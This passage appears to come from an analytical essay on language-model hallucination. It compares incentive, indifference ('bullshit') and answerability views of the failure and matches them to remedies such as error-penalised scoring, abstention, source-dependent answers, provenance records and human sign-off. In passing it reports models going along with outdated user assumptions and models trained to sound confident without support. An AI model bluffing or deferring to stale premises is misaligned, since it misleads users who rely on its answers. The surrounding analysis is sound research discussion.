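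To find outdated conclusions, Chae and colleagues had a language model record which facts or earlier conclusions supported each new one. In the longest chains of reasoning, tracing these records from a corrected fact found only about half of the conclusions that had used it, but at least 95% of those that needed repair, compared with about two thirds for random records of the same size. The missing support did little harm because the records nearly always included enough to establish the conclusion, and a conclusion still holds if that recorded support does, even when other facts have changed.

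In ordinary conversation, people don't announce which of their earlier statements have become outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which this happens. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later, so an assistant asked to plan the week's commute should not suggest cycling. The best model evaluated answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often went along with questions that assumed the old situation.

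The memory software that developers add to agents doesn't necessarily help. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Mem0 destroys the chain of evidence by overwriting or deleting conflicting entries, and Zep marks an outdated link as invalid but doesn't re-evaluate what depended on it. Deletion is also a poor way to retract a record. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. A user who asks why a chatbot has changed its answer also needs the old one.

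Yang and Jia used models' own falsehoods but didn't test what followed from them. The other experiments did test consequences, but only those of facts that researchers had supplied. In a fuller test that combined these approaches, researchers would wait for a model to fabricate a dissertation title, have it write a short biography that relies on the title, and then give it either a true or a false correction. They would check every sentence of the revised biography and ask about the dissertation again in a new conversation. A chatbot that passed would have much of what Jovanović means by repair, although it would have lost nothing by being wrong.

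### Matching remedies to diagnoses

Each view leads most naturally to certain remedies, and each has reasons to expect those remedies to fall short.

| Remedy | View that recommends it | What that view expects to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring that penalises errors | Incentive | Questions for which the user hasn't said how costly an error would be |
| Abstention | Incentive | Errors that the model has no sign of |
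| Answers that depend on sources | Indifference, in Fisher's version | Answers that are wrong because the source is |
| Records of where claims came from | Answerability | Nobody who bears the cost of an error |
| Human sign-off | Answerability | People who sign without checking |

Someone who holds the incentive view would change the scoring and expect models to abstain more as a result. The other two views give no reason to object, since "I don't know" is better than a blind guess under both. A defender of the indifference view would also want a measure like the Bullshit Index, because an error penalty is the same whether the model is ignorant or bluffing.

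All three views also support making answers depend on sources, but for different reasons. On the incentive view, a source is useful because it makes the answer more likely to be right. On Fisher's view, consulting the source stops the answer from being bullshit. On the answerability view, the source gives the reader something to examine. Developers could build the same search tool and still disagree about whether it had worked. Those who hold the incentive view would judge it by whether its answers were right, while those who hold either of the other views would also check whether the sources had made any difference to the answers.

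Records of where claims came from go further than citations because they show which inputs the software used and when. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues for keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved. If a company learned that Microsoft's page gives a different title for Kalai's thesis, it could use these records to find every saved answer that had relied on the page. This remedy comes from the answerability view, but Chae and colleagues found a gain from removing outdated conclusions, so someone who cares only about accuracy also has a reason to adopt it.

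Human sign-off is the most expensive remedy, and the court cases show how easily it becomes a formality. The other remedies can make it more useful by showing the signer where to look. Boudourides suggests that libraries compare machine-written catalogue records with a trusted source and send a record to a person only if it differs too much. This would save effort but miss any mistakes that are also in the trusted source.

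The views differ most on when mitigation is finished. If a chatbot gave the right title for 999 out of 1,000 dissertations but never cited anything, little would be left to fix on the incentive view. But someone who held the answerability view would still want a university library to have a source and a responsible person behind each entry.

### Whether the framing changes what an engineer does

An engineer might object that evaluation and mitigation don't require a theory of hallucination. The same remedies are available on every view, so the sensible course is to try them and keep whatever reduces false answers without unreasonable drawbacks. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that users encounter confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them, whatever people call the phenomenon.

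The objection is right about names, since replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" doesn't change any code. It is also right about many products. A quiz app, for example, needs correct answers and little else, so its developers can ignore the dispute.

Engineers have to decide how to measure what works before they can keep it. One hypothetical system gives the right title for 95% of dissertations and a wrong title for the other 5%, and never cites a source. Another gives the right title for 90%, each with a document that confirms it, and abstains on the rest. These are the two systems' average scores on the three measures used for the five replies.

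| System | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Checkable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| More answers, no sources | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fewer answers, all with sources | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first system scores higher on plain accuracy, the two tie with a one-point penalty, and the second scores higher on support. An engineer who chooses one of these measures takes a position on what the failure is, even without a theory of it.

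The indifference view changes engineering less than the answerability view does, because its defenders have mostly argued about how to describe models, not how to build them. It is most useful for diagnosing errors. Two models may give the same wrong title, one because its internal state favours that title and the other because training has rewarded it for sounding sure. Better data or a search tool could help the first model, but the second may keep making confident, unsupported claims until developers change the reward.
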